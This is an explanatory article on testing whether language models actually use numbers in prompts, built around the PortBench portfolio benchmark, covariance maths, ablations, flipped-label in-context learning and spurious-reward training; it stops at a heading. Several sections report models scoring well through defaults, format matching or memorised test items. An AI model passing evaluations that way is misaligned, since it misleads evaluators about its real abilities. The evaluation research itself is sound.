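# Do language models use the numbers they are given? Covariance matrices, answer formats and how to test the difference

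## Covariance, portfolio weights and why the question arises

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its input often contains numbers, such as a table of laboratory results, monthly sales figures or a matrix of statistics about share prices. Many numerical questions have a familiar kind of answer that a model could produce from general knowledge, so a reply that looks right does not show that the model used the numbers it was given. Finding out whether it did is a problem in AI evaluation, the study of how to measure what AI systems can do.

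Portfolio choice is an unusually clear case of the problem. A user gives the model a covariance matrix, a table showing how much each investment's return varies and how far each pair of returns moves together, and asks what share of the money to place in each investment. If the model replies with shares that sum to one and are close to the correct ones, the user can't tell from the reply alone whether it needed the matrix. *PORTBENCH* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) tested ten models on questions of this kind, with and without the covariance figures. With the figures, every model scored at least 0.956 out of 1 on the two-asset version.

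### Prompts, questions and scores

A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives a model, usually an instruction and any data the task needs. One sample question in the PortBench benchmark concerns four assets, listed by their market codes: VLUE (a fund of cheaply priced American shares), XRP-USD (a cryptocurrency), DBC (a commodity fund) and BIL (a fund of short-term US Treasury bills). The prompt supplies mean returns, a covariance matrix and a risk-free interest rate of 4%. The task is to find the weights, meaning the fraction of the money that goes into each asset, that give the best ratio of return to risk. The correct answer puts 0.999 of the money into BIL. Someone who recognised that code could guess, without looking at the matrix, that BIL should have a heavy weight.

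A benchmark is a fixed collection of such questions and a rule for scoring the replies. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls each question a test item and each attempt a trial. In an automated evaluation, no person judges the individual answers. Testers also choose inference settings, which affect how the model generates its reply. The best known is temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Zhao and colleagues set it to zero, but the International Network warns that replies can still vary, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

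PortBench scores portfolio questions by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the model's weights and the correct weights, with one coordinate per asset. The score is 1 when the two sets of weights are proportional and 0 when they have no asset in common. A missing or unreadable reply also gets 0, so a reply that breaks off halfway counts the same as a portfolio made up entirely of the wrong assets. The model's score for that type of task is its average over fifty questions.

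*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon, and then examines the claim that the benchmark's makers draw from the results. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. For a portfolio question, the metric is the cosine score and the claim might be that the model can allocate money using covariances. The score supports that claim only if the covariances affected the answers. Evaluators use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence for construct validity.

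There is also a gap between a model's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean.

### Variance, covariance and correlation

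Take two assets, A and B, over 200 trading days. Every day, A's return is either one percentage point above its average or one point below, and B's is either two points above or two below. Each asset's return is above its average on half the days.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so A has a variance of 1 and B a variance of 4, both in squared percentage points. The square root of variance is the standard deviation, usually called volatility in finance. Volatility is 1% for A and 2% for B.

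Covariance shows whether the good days coincide, which neither of these figures does. It is the mean, over all days, of A's distance from its average multiplied by B's distance from its average, with the signs kept. If the two assets move in the same direction on 130 days and in opposite directions on 70, the product is +2 on the 130 days and −2 on the 70, so the covariance is (260 − 140)/200 = 0.6. Dividing by the two volatilities gives the correlation, 0.6/(1 × 2) = 0.3. Correlation is easier to read than covariance because it has no units and always lies between −1 and 1. If the volatilities are known, each can be calculated from the other.

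The covariance matrix for this pair is small:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 4.0 |

The variances run down the diagonal and the covariance appears twice, since A's covariance with B is the same as B's with A.

These numbers determine how much a mixture of the two assets will vary. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, built his account of investment on the formula for it. With weights w₁ and w₂, variances s₁² and s₂², and covariance c, the variance of the portfolio's return is

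V = w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + 2w₁w₂c

With half the money in each asset, the portfolio's variance is 0.25 + 1 + 0.3 = 1.55, so its volatility is about 1.24%. If the returns were uncorrelated, the last term would be zero and the volatility would be 1.12%. The volatility would rise to 1.5%, the average of the two assets' volatilities, if the returns were perfectly positively correlated, and there would be no benefit from diversification.

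Because of this last term, the number of holdings is a poor guide to how well an investor has spread the risk. Markowitz compared a portfolio of sixty railway securities with one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing. The railway portfolio is less diversified because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. He advised investors to avoid securities with high covariances among themselves. When holdings tend strongly to move together, the portfolio's returns stay widely dispersed however many holdings there are. He later named this limit the "law of the average covariance" in *Markowitz Revisited* (1976).

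With n equally weighted assets, the portfolio's variance is the average variance divided by n, plus the average covariance multiplied by (1 − 1/n). As n grows, the portfolio's variance therefore comes to depend almost entirely on the covariances. Suppose sixty securities each have a volatility of 2%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the portfolio's volatility is 1.43%, and going from sixty securities to a thousand only reduces it to about 1.41%. If the correlation is 0.1, the portfolio's volatility is already down to 0.68% with sixty securities. The covariances also far outnumber the variances, since a matrix for sixty assets holds 60 variances and 1,770 distinct covariances.

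### Two portfolio problems

In Markowitz's model, investors want higher expected return and lower variance. He calls a portfolio efficient if no other offers a higher expected return without more variance, or less variance without a lower expected return. The minimum-variance portfolio is at one end of the efficient set, and its weights make the variance of the return as small as the constraints allow.

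For two assets ordinary calculus finds it. Since the weights sum to one, replace w₂ with 1 − w₁ in the formula for V, differentiate with respect to w₁ and set the result to zero. Rearranging gives

w₁ = (s₂² − c) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2c)

For assets A and B this is (4 − 0.6)/(1 + 4 − 1.2) = 3.4/3.8 = 0.895, which leaves 0.105 for B. The resulting volatility is 0.98%, a little below the 1% of A alone. People tend not to guess that adding a small amount of the riskier asset can lower the portfolio's volatility.

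The weight on A changes with the covariance even when both volatilities stay the same. At a correlation of −0.3 the weight is 0.742, at zero it is 0.8, and at 0.5 it is exactly 1. Above 0.5 the formula returns a weight greater than 1, which would mean selling B short (selling borrowed units of it). PortBench rules out short sales, as Markowitz did, so the weight is capped at 1 and the portfolio holds no B.

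Minimising variance takes no account of what the assets earn. The maximum-Sharpe problem does. The Sharpe ratio, a measure that the economist William Sharpe developed, is the portfolio's return minus the risk-free return, divided by the portfolio's volatility. MathWorld's *Sharpe Ratio* describes it as the reward per unit of risk. The maximum-Sharpe portfolio is the set of weights with the highest expected value of this ratio:

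maximise (w·μ − r) / √(wᵀΣw), with all weights at least zero and summing to one

Here w is the list of weights, μ the list of expected returns, r the risk-free rate and Σ the covariance matrix. The expression wᵀΣw is the portfolio variance for any number of assets. It is the sum of all the matrix entries, each multiplied by the weights of the two assets it refers to. Covariances appear only in the denominator and expected returns only in the numerator. With three or more assets and no negative weights allowed, no single simple formula covers every case, and Zhao and colleagues compute the correct answer with a numerical optimiser.

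### Why a covariance matrix is a good thing to test with

Portfolio questions are useful for testing partly because the right answer can be calculated. The correct weights in PortBench's portfolio questions follow from the supplied estimates, which are based on 60 trading days of past returns and are taken as given. A computer can therefore write and mark thousands of questions without a person judging each one. A benchmark that scored models on picking next year's best portfolio would mostly measure luck, because nobody knows which portfolio that will be.

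The matrix must also be symmetric, with no negative entries on its diagonal, and no covariance can exceed the product of the two volatilities in absolute value. More generally, no combination of weights may give a negative variance. A tester can change the matrix, check that the new one is valid, and compute the correct answer exactly. Few other inputs to a language model allow this. If a tester changes a paragraph of a news story, it is often debatable how much the right answer should change.

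What makes the test worth running, though, is that sensible answers exist which ignore covariance entirely. Investors use some of them on purpose. Two of the standard strategies that Zhao and colleagues compare models against are equal weighting, which divides the money evenly, and weighting in inverse proportion to volatility, which gives calmer assets more. Both always produce valid weights. For assets A and B, the covariance-free answers compare with the correct one as follows:

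| Answer | Weight on A | Weight on B | Volatility | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum variance (correct) | 0.895 | 0.105 | 0.98% | 1.000 |
| All in the calmer asset | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.00% | 0.993 |
| Inverse to variance | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1.00% | 0.992 |
| Inverse to volatility | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.07% | 0.941 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.24% | 0.785 |

Putting everything into the less volatile asset requires no calculation and still gets a cosine score of 0.993. This is only one example, and the shortcuts would score lower on others. At a correlation of −0.3, putting everything into that asset scores about 0.945. The cosine score alone also cannot show whether a model that scores 0.99 took a shortcut or did the full calculation and rounded its answer roughly.

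This matters for evaluation because a score that testers credit to calculation may not carry over to cases where the numbers are unusual and the habitual answer is bad. Bean and colleagues draw a parallel with mathematics exams that forbid calculators. The setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so results on those problems would not predict performance on larger numbers.

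## Using a number and matching the form of an answer

Take assets A and B again, with volatilities of 1% and 2% and a covariance of 0.6. Suppose a model correctly replies that the minimum-variance portfolio holds 0.895 of A and 0.105 of B. Whether the model used the 0.6 depends on how it would have replied to a prompt with a different covariance. It also depends on what "used" means, because people apply the word to at least four abilities, some much easier to show than others.

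### What counts as use

The least demanding test asks the model to read a number back. For example, when asked for the covariance of A and B, it answers 0.6. A pass rules out some simple explanations for later mistakes, such as a prompt that lost its last lines or a model that mixes up the rows. But copying a figure is a separate ability from calculating with it, so a model can copy perfectly and then write down weights that have no connection with the figure.

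Sensitivity is a stronger requirement, which means that the answer changes when the number changes. If the tester changes the covariance from 0.6 to −0.6, which changes the correlation from 0.3 to −0.3, and the model returns different weights, the covariance probably had some effect. But replies can also differ between identical runs, so the tester has to run the unchanged prompt several times to see how much the weights vary when the prompt stays the same.

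A model can respond to a number and still use it badly. When the covariance changes sign, the correct weight on A falls from 0.895 to 0.742, because B now tends to offset A's movements and so deserves a larger share. A model that raised the weight to 0.95 would have moved in the wrong direction, while one that lowered it to 0.88 would have moved in the right direction but only a tenth of the way. People who say that a model used a covariance matrix usually mean at least that its answer changed in the right direction and by the right amount, though the amount is a matter of degree.

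The most demanding requirement is a general method, one that works even on numbers unlikely to be in the model's training data. Anyone who plans to give the model next month's matrix needs this. Volatilities of 1% and 2% with a correlation of 0.3 look like a textbook exercise, so a better test is volatilities of 1.37% and 2.91% with a covariance of −0.846, for which the correct weight on the less volatile asset is 0.774. If a model gets cases like this right over a wide range, it has a general method, whether that is arithmetic written out in the reply, a short program or an unidentified internal process.

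A number could affect a model's answer even if the model misquotes it when asked, so reading back isn't a precondition for the rest. But a correct response does imply sensitivity, and a general method implies correct responses.

### Looking right without the number

Format matching means producing an answer of the expected form whose content does not depend on the supplied input. The content might differ from run to run. A model can match the form of valid portfolio weights without using the data, because the instructions in the prompt describe that form.

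A default answer has fixed content as well as a fixed form. Equal weights are the obvious default for portfolios, and 1 is a natural default for the position-sizing questions in PortBench. These questions ask what fraction of a portfolio may go into a single asset. The formula of Zhao and colleagues divides a loss limit by the asset's 99% value at risk (the one-day loss that it exceeded on only 1% of past days) and caps the result at 1. In one sample question, the asset is VCIT, a corporate bond fund, the limit is 10% and the value at risk is 0.34%, so the quotient is 29.4 and the answer is 1. With a 10% limit, the answer is 1 for any asset whose value at risk is below 10%. That includes most funds of shares or bonds, so a model that always answered 1 would do well on questions like this.

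A model may also know about the items named in the prompt, such as the Treasury bill fund BIL. A tester could remove that clue by replacing the market codes with letters. A model can even recall a whole question and its answer if both were public before it was trained.

A model may instead follow a rule of thumb that uses the volatilities but not the covariance, such as weighting each asset in inverse proportion to its volatility. This is hard to detect because the answer still changes with the prompt. If B's volatility rises from 2% to 3% and the correlation stays at 0.3, the correct weight on A rises from 0.895 to 0.988, and the weight under this rule rises from 0.667 to 0.75.

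It is too coarse to say that "the model used the matrix" without specifying which numbers it used. A rule based on volatility uses only the diagonal, which contains two of the three distinct numbers for two assets and 60 of the 1,830 for 60 assets.

### Three awkward cases

Another sample question from PortBench concerns XLY, a fund of American consumer companies, and STIP, a fund of short-dated inflation-linked bonds. Their daily volatilities are 1.23% and 0.21%, and their mean annual returns are 20.16% and 5.04%. The task is to find the minimum-variance weights that still give an annual return of at least 12.24%. Minimising variance alone would put nearly everything into STIP and miss the target, so the answer is the smallest holding of XLY that reaches it:

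(0.1224 − 0.0504) / (0.2016 − 0.0504) = 0.476

The covariance does not appear in this formula, and it can't affect whether the formula applies. Whatever the correlation, the minimum-variance portfolio has at most 14.6% of its money in XLY, and at that weight it would return only 7.2%.

A model that reads the covariance, works out that it doesn't affect the answer and sets it aside will give the same weights whatever the covariance is. It fails the sensitivity requirement even though it has treated the number correctly. The question is at fault, because sensitivity is a fair requirement only for input-dependent questions, whose correct answer changes when the supplied input changes. A model that never read the covariance would give the same reply to this question, so use is a property of a model's behaviour over a set of questions.

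Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example of the opposite case. On PortBench's maximum-Sharpe questions, its average score was 0.280 with the covariance matrix in the prompt and 0.710 without it. Its replies were sensitive to the matrix, but including it made the scores much worse. Zhao and colleagues at first attributed this to a parsing failure caused by the matrix's layout. Since an unparseable answer scores zero, a batch of broken replies could account for the whole drop, even if the remaining replies were good. A test that only looks for a difference in scores therefore doesn't distinguish between a model using the matrix to work out its answer and the matrix merely disrupting the answer.

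In the last case, the model takes a shortcut, which may or may not use the covariance. A model that always puts everything into the less volatile asset doesn't use it, even though its answer for A and B is exactly right whenever their correlation is 0.5 or more. Another model might compare the correlation with the ratio of the two volatilities (1/2 in this example), answer "all A" if the correlation is at least as large, and do the full calculation otherwise. This shortcut saves a good deal of arithmetic, but it counts as use because the answer changes, as it should, when the covariance crosses the threshold. A model doesn't have to follow the textbook derivation to use a number, as long as its answers depend on the number in the right way.

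### Valid replies with wrong contents

Models can answer portfolio questions in the right format but with the wrong content. In a supplementary test, Zhao and colleagues asked each model for 50 structured decisions on position sizing and 50 on allocation. The replies had to be in JSON, a plain-text format in which every value has a named field, so that a program can read the reply without interpreting prose. HY3-Preview, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, returned valid JSON for all 100 items, but none exactly matched the correct answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched exactly on 40 of the 50 position-sizing items and 47 of the 50 allocation items.

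An exact match requires every field in the reply to be right, while the field score gives partial credit for each correct field. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose every decision has four fields. A model that gets three of them right on every item has an average field score of 0.75 but an exact-match rate of 0. A model that gets every field right on three quarters of the items and every field wrong on the rest has the same field score but an exact-match rate of 0.75, so an investor could act on most of its replies but none of the first model's.

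HY3-Preview was closer to the first pattern. Of its replies, 39 on position sizing and 44 on allocation were partly right. This is evidence against the harshest reading, that the model filled in a template and ignored the question. One recurring mistake in a single field would be enough to produce zero exact matches. So the test shows that a model can master the form completely without ever getting the contents fully right. It does not establish format matching in the strict sense, where the contents don't depend on the input, because exact-match scores on fixed questions can't show whether they do.

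HY3-Preview's results also show how much depends on the scoring rule. On the benchmark's ordinary two-asset questions, it averaged a cosine score of 0.975, against 1.00 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The gap is therefore 0.025 on this measure and 0.94 on the other, although the two sets of items may differ in more than their scoring. A model can get a cosine score of about 0.975 even with the wrong sign on the covariance. For A and B, it would put 0.742 into A instead of 0.895 and still score 0.976. But a single blank reply among fifty perfect ones lowers the average to 0.98, so an average of 0.975 may also come from almost flawless work.

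*BiasMix-Finance*, a benchmark built on sixteen exchange-traded funds, describes a related failure in which language models produce plausible-sounding portfolios that break basic limits on risk, fees and diversification without warning. To fix this, a program first enforces a strict JSON layout, then checks the weights against numerical caps. If the weights break a cap, the program replaces them with the nearest portfolio that satisfies the caps. The second check is needed because a reply in the correct layout can still break them. Even a portfolio that passes both checks may not reflect how the funds move together, since weights can satisfy every cap and still come from a default.

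### Worked examples with the wrong labels

Researchers met a version of this problem several years earlier, with words instead of numbers. Prompts often include a few solved cases before the new one, such as sixteen film reviews, each marked positive or negative, followed by a seventeenth for the model to mark. This is usually called in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the prompt while its parameters stay the same. Models are generally more accurate with such examples. A natural explanation is that the model learns from the labels which reviews count as positive.

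Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested that explanation by replacing the labels in the prompt's examples with random ones. They used six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, with two ways of extracting an answer from each, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They compared prompts with no examples, correctly labelled examples and randomly labelled examples. The models kept most of the benefit of having examples even when the labels were random. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases, and by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

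With only two possible labels, half of the random ones are right by chance, so the prompts could still have contained some correct information. Min and colleagues therefore also tested examples in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a model trained specifically to learn from examples, kept 92% of the benefit in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

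Other variants showed that the examples helped mostly by demonstrating what the texts were like, which labels were allowed and how to lay out the answer. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label itself. When the prompt contained only the texts or only the labels, the examples were roughly useless or worse. In one set-up, random sentences paired with random labels from the right set preserved 95% of the benefit in classification.

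That is close to format matching, but the comparison with a covariance matrix is limited. A film review contains evidence of its own sentiment, and the model has already learned in training that "dreadful" is negative, so the labels in the examples are largely redundant. The covariance of two assets is not redundant in this way, because the rest of the prompt may not imply it. Min and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may fail on tasks where the model has not already learned how inputs relate to labels. They also found larger effects in some cases, up to nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news phrases.

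Later work flipped all the labels in the examples, so that "positive" marked the bad reviews. The examples then followed a consistent rule that contradicted what the model knew. When answers are scored against the true labels, a model that ignores the flipped labels keeps its normal accuracy, while one that follows them perfectly scores near zero. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reports this test on several families of models. The accuracy of small models hardly changed, but that of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. This is far below guessing, so the model was mostly following the flipped labels.

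They also replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar", so models could learn which label belonged to which kind of text only from the examples. Large models lost much less accuracy from this change than small ones did, so the larger models could follow the supplied labels when they had to. The random labels in the 2022 experiments followed no consistent rule, and falling back on prior knowledge was reasonable. The lack of an effect there therefore did not show that models are unable to use labels.

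Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, made Google's PaLM models better at learning the meaning of "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped labels. It strengthened both the ability to pick up a new rule and the tendency to stick to a familiar one. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while none of the instruction-tuned versions fell clearly below guessing.

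Flipping the labels on the examples in a prompt also affects smaller models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that flipped labels usually made LLaMa and Falcon models perform significantly worse. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, also tested flipped labels, using eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of the film reviews in one dataset correctly when given eight correct examples, and 47.4% when given eight flipped ones. The model therefore neither ignored the flipped examples, which would have kept its accuracy above 90%, nor followed them consistently, which would have brought it below 10%.

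The pattern is easier to see on news articles with four possible topics. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 43.9% when the example labels were systematically wrong, but only 20.8% of the replies agreed with the altered labels. About a third matched neither the truth nor the examples. The labels affected the replies, but the replies did not follow them correctly, much as with Kimi-K2.6 and the matrix.

One of Krishna Kumar's results suggests the opposite. When deciding whether two questions were duplicates, the same Llama model was right 40.6% of the time without examples, 71.6% with examples whose labels were all wrong, and 78.4% with correctly labelled examples. On that dataset, roughly four fifths of the improvement came from having examples, regardless of their labels, in line with what Min and colleagues had found on other models three years earlier.

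### Rewards for form alone

Training can also raise a score through form. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks each final answer and returns a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded kinds of reply more likely. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues replaced the check with signals that were no guide to correctness. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models made significant gains on standard mathematics tests even when the reward was random, given for incorrect answers, or based only on the reply's format, regardless of the answer.

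*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward signals, reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward contains even less information than a format reward, since it doesn't even favour a tidy layout. Llama and OLMo2, two other families of models, improved little or got worse. Most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model.

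Several groups have tried to explain this. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with random and incorrect rewards, but not with rewards for format alone. They explain the result partly by format. Chat models expect a template, a fixed set of markers around the user's question. The base Qwen model had never seen this template, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the testers applied it. Without the template, the model did about as well before the reward training as the trained model did at the end. Much of the apparent progress in mathematics therefore came from the model learning to handle the template.

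The rest of their explanation is that the model recalls the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. In one example the prompt broke off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and a related Qwen model supplied the rest of the question and the right answer, 7, even though the answer depends on the number 2²⁴, which was not in the prompt. On a test set released after the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B never reproduced the missing text and answered only 2% of the cut-off problems correctly.

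Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers, so that nobody could have published the answers beforehand. A five-step problem might combine squares, cubes and nested fractions and have the answer 8586.00036544592. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps grew, as one would expect if the model was calculating and sometimes made mistakes. Training with correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

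Fresh numbers don't remove every shortcut. In that five-step problem, the two squares outside the fraction add up to 8586. A model that left out the fraction would be off by less than 0.0004, and would still get credit if the marking allowed enough rounding.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account, in which the gains come from test problems that leaked into the training data. It argues that none of the datasets used for its own reinforcement learning appears among the listed training sources of Qwen2.5-Math, and that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its choices among possible next words. But the evidence of Wu and colleagues is about the test problems, which could have leaked even if the reinforcement learning datasets did not. *Checking the Checkers* lists two further explanations. One is that a limit on the size of each training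 update amplifies habits the model already has, in particular reasoning in the style of computer code. The other is that strong models can benefit from poor rewards, since gains have also appeared outside the Qwen family. The studies differ in their prompts, settings and models, and the review treats the question as open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), once with an instruction to solve a maths problem and once without. Neither version contained a problem to solve, but the model responded differently to the two kinds of training. The proposed explanation is that the instruction brings out behaviour the model can already produce, and that some of the random updates happen to reinforce it. If so, a format reward could improve scores without teaching any mathematics,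 by making an existing ability appear more reliably.

Whichever explanation is right, a correct answer to a test question older than the model is weak evidence that the model worked it out. PortBench has less of this problem than MATH-500. A program generated its questions, and its test set uses market data from 2024 and 2025, so the exact weights are unlikely to have been in any model's training text. Familiar asset names and default answers are more serious concerns for PortBench, as are questions like the one about XLY and STIP, where the covariance doesn't change the correct answer.

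## Whether the correct answer depends on the matrix at all

One way to test whether a model uses a covariance matrix is an ablation, which means deleting the matrix from the prompt and asking again. Zhao and colleagues ran one on PortBench's portfolio questions. In the full condition the prompt contained all the statistics, and in the restricted condition it lacked the covariance figures. The ablation difference is the average score in the full condition minus that in the restricted condition.

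A model that relies on the matrix should score lower without it if the correct answer depends on the matrix and the scoring rule deducts a noticeable amount for answers that ignore it. If either condition fails, a model that calculates with the covariances and a model that ignores them get nearly the same scores, with or without the matrix.

In the two-asset questions, the restricted prompt omits the covariance and the correlation but keeps both volatilities and both mean returns. In the maximum-Sharpe questions, it omits the whole matrix, including the variances, but keeps the mean returns. The calculations below use the formulas in the PortBench paper, but Zhao and colleagues did not report these results.

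### When the return floor settles the answer

PortBench's two-asset questions set a minimum return, called the return floor. In the question about XLY and STIP, the floor alone fixes the weight on XLY at 0.476, and a short proof shows why no covariance could change this.

Without the floor, the minimum-variance weight on XLY would be

w = (t² − c) / (x² + t² − 2c)

where x = 0.0123 is the volatility of XLY, t = 0.0021 is the volatility of STIP and c is their covariance. Differentiating with respect to c gives

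dw/dc = (t² − x²) / (x² + t² − 2c)²

This is negative because XLY is the more volatile fund, so the weight on XLY is largest when the covariance is at its minimum. That happens at a correlation of −1, where the formula simplifies to t/(x + t) = 0.0021/0.0144 = 0.146. The weight falls to 0.028 at a correlation of zero, and is zero at correlations of 0.171 and above.

The portfolio's variance is a U-shaped function of the weight on XLY, with its minimum at a weight of 0.146 or lower. The floor allows only weights of 0.476 and above, where variance rises with the weight, so the floor binds and the best allowed weight is always 0.476.

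The same argument works for any pair in which the more volatile asset has the higher mean return. The threshold is the less volatile asset's volatility divided by the sum of the two volatilities. If the floor requires at least that fraction of the money to be in the more volatile asset, the covariance is irrelevant. The threshold is never more than a half, so the covariance can't matter when the floor is a half or more.

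With a lower floor, the correct answer can depend partly on the covariance. A floor of 5.8% for XLY and STIP, for example, would require only 5% of the money in XLY. The answer would then be 0.05 for every correlation above about −0.15. A more negative correlation would raise it to at most 0.146.

According to the first version of the PortBench paper, the floor binds in about half of the two-asset questions by construction. Only the other half of the fifty questions therefore test whether a model uses the covariance. If deleting the covariance lowers a model's score by 0.04 on each of those and doesn't change its score on the rest, the average over the whole set falls by only 0.02.

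### How little the cosine score takes off

Even where the covariance changes the answer, ignoring it may barely lower the score. A model that has lost the covariance can assume that it is zero. For assets A and B, whose correlation is 0.3, this gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The direction of these weights is only about 7 degrees from that of the correct weights, 0.895 and 0.105, so they score 0.992.

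Other measures are stricter. Total-variation similarity is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, which is the share of the money in the right place. In this example it is 0.905, because 9.5% of the money is in the wrong asset. Zhao and colleagues use this measure in a different part of PortBench, where models manage a simulated portfolio. A third measure, excess variance, is the percentage by which the portfolio's variance exceeds the lowest possible variance. Here the variance is 0.992 and the minimum is 0.958, so the excess is 3.6%.

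The gap between the measures depends on the correlation. The following table scores the same answer, 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, for several possible true correlations:

| True correlation | Correct weight on A | Cosine score | Total-variation similarity | Excess variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.674 | 0.979 | 0.874 | 153% |
| −0.5 | 0.714 | 0.991 | 0.914 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |
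| 0.3 | 0.895 | 0.992 | 0.905 | 3.6% |
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.800 | 38% |

At a correlation of −0.9, the movements of A and B nearly cancel out in the right mixture. An investor who used weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would have two and a half times the lowest possible variance, yet those weights would still score 0.979. Their score is at least 0.970 at every correlation.

On any two-asset question in PortBench, a solver who knows the volatilities but not the covariance can get a cosine score of at least 0.924. Without a return floor, the correct answer always lies between two extremes. One puts everything into the less volatile asset, and the other, which is correct at a correlation of −1, weights each asset in inverse proportion to its volatility. These extremes are at most 45 degrees apart, so an answer midway between them is off by at most 22.5 degrees. A return floor can only narrow the range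 or fix the answer outright.

A competent solver without the covariance can therefore always limit its loss to 0.076 on any question, and to 0.027 for A and B. A larger drop would mean that the model handled the missing covariance badly, for instance by refusing to answer. Under total-variation similarity, the same strategy of aiming for the middle could lose up to 0.25, so scoring the replies that way would give a tester about three times as much room to see an effect.

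In practice there was almost no room at all. Five of the ten models averaged 1.00 on the two-asset questions without the covariance.

The best measure depends on the purpose. Total-variation similarity shows most directly whether the weights moved. Excess variance shows whether the mistake would matter to an investor, but it can be tiny for a visibly wrong answer because variance changes slowly near its minimum. The cosine score can in principle separate a model that ignores the covariance from one that uses it, since ignoring it scores 0.992 instead of 1 on the question about A and B. But a single blank reply among fifty lowers the average more than ignoring the covariance would on fifty questions like that one.

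### What the names of the assets give away

The matrix can matter more in maximum-Sharpe questions, because the restricted prompt also lacks the variances. In the sample question whose correct answer is a weight of 0.999 in BIL, equal weights score only 0.50. But a model that recognises BIL as a Treasury bill fund can put everything into it and score 1.000 to three decimal places.

Some invented but realistic figures show why recognising the fund is enough. Suppose a Treasury bill fund returns 4.3% a year with a volatility of 0.2%, and a share fund returns 12% with a volatility of 15%. With a risk-free rate of 4%, their Sharpe ratios are 1.5 and 0.53. The best mixture of the two holds at least 0.987 in the bill fund whatever the correlation between them. This is because the bill fund's variance is very low, which anyone who recognises the fund would know without the matrix.

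Besides the names, models can get clues from the news or company filings that come with all of PortBench's maximum-Sharpe questions. That text remains when the matrix is deleted.

A model may also have memorised what markets did in a particular period. Shi and Hollifield (2024), in *Predictive Power of LLMs in Financial Markets*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo for this, whose training data ran to September 2021. They gave it the Federal Reserve's summaries of regional economic conditions and asked how US shares and bonds would be correlated. The prompt told the model that it knew nothing about that year or later. On an eleven-step answer scale, its errors were significantly smaller for months before September 2021 than for later ones. The evidence was weaker when only three answers were allowed (negative, none or positive). The later months may simply have been harder to predict, but memorisation of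 the earlier ones would also explain the result.

Shi and Hollifield also ran a small ablation in which they added the correlations of the previous three months to the prompt. The errors did not fall, and with three possible answers they rose. Past correlations are only a rough guide to future ones, and nobody could have calculated the right answer from them, so this result doesn't show that the model ignored the figures. PortBench avoids this problem by taking the supplied estimates as given.

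The models tested on PortBench may still be recalling market history, since they date from 2026 and the test questions use prices from 2024 and 2025. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, cite earlier work in which language models reproduced exact past prices of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. To separate this kind of memory from a steady opinion about a company, they have the model complete a sentence about whether the company's shares went up or down after each of twelve dates. Confidence that varies widely between dates may come from memory of what happened, while confidence that hardly changes probably reflects a general view of the company. The fact that BIL is safe is general knowledge of this sort, so hiding the name might stop a model from using it, but hiding the dates would not.

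### How far hiding the names changes results

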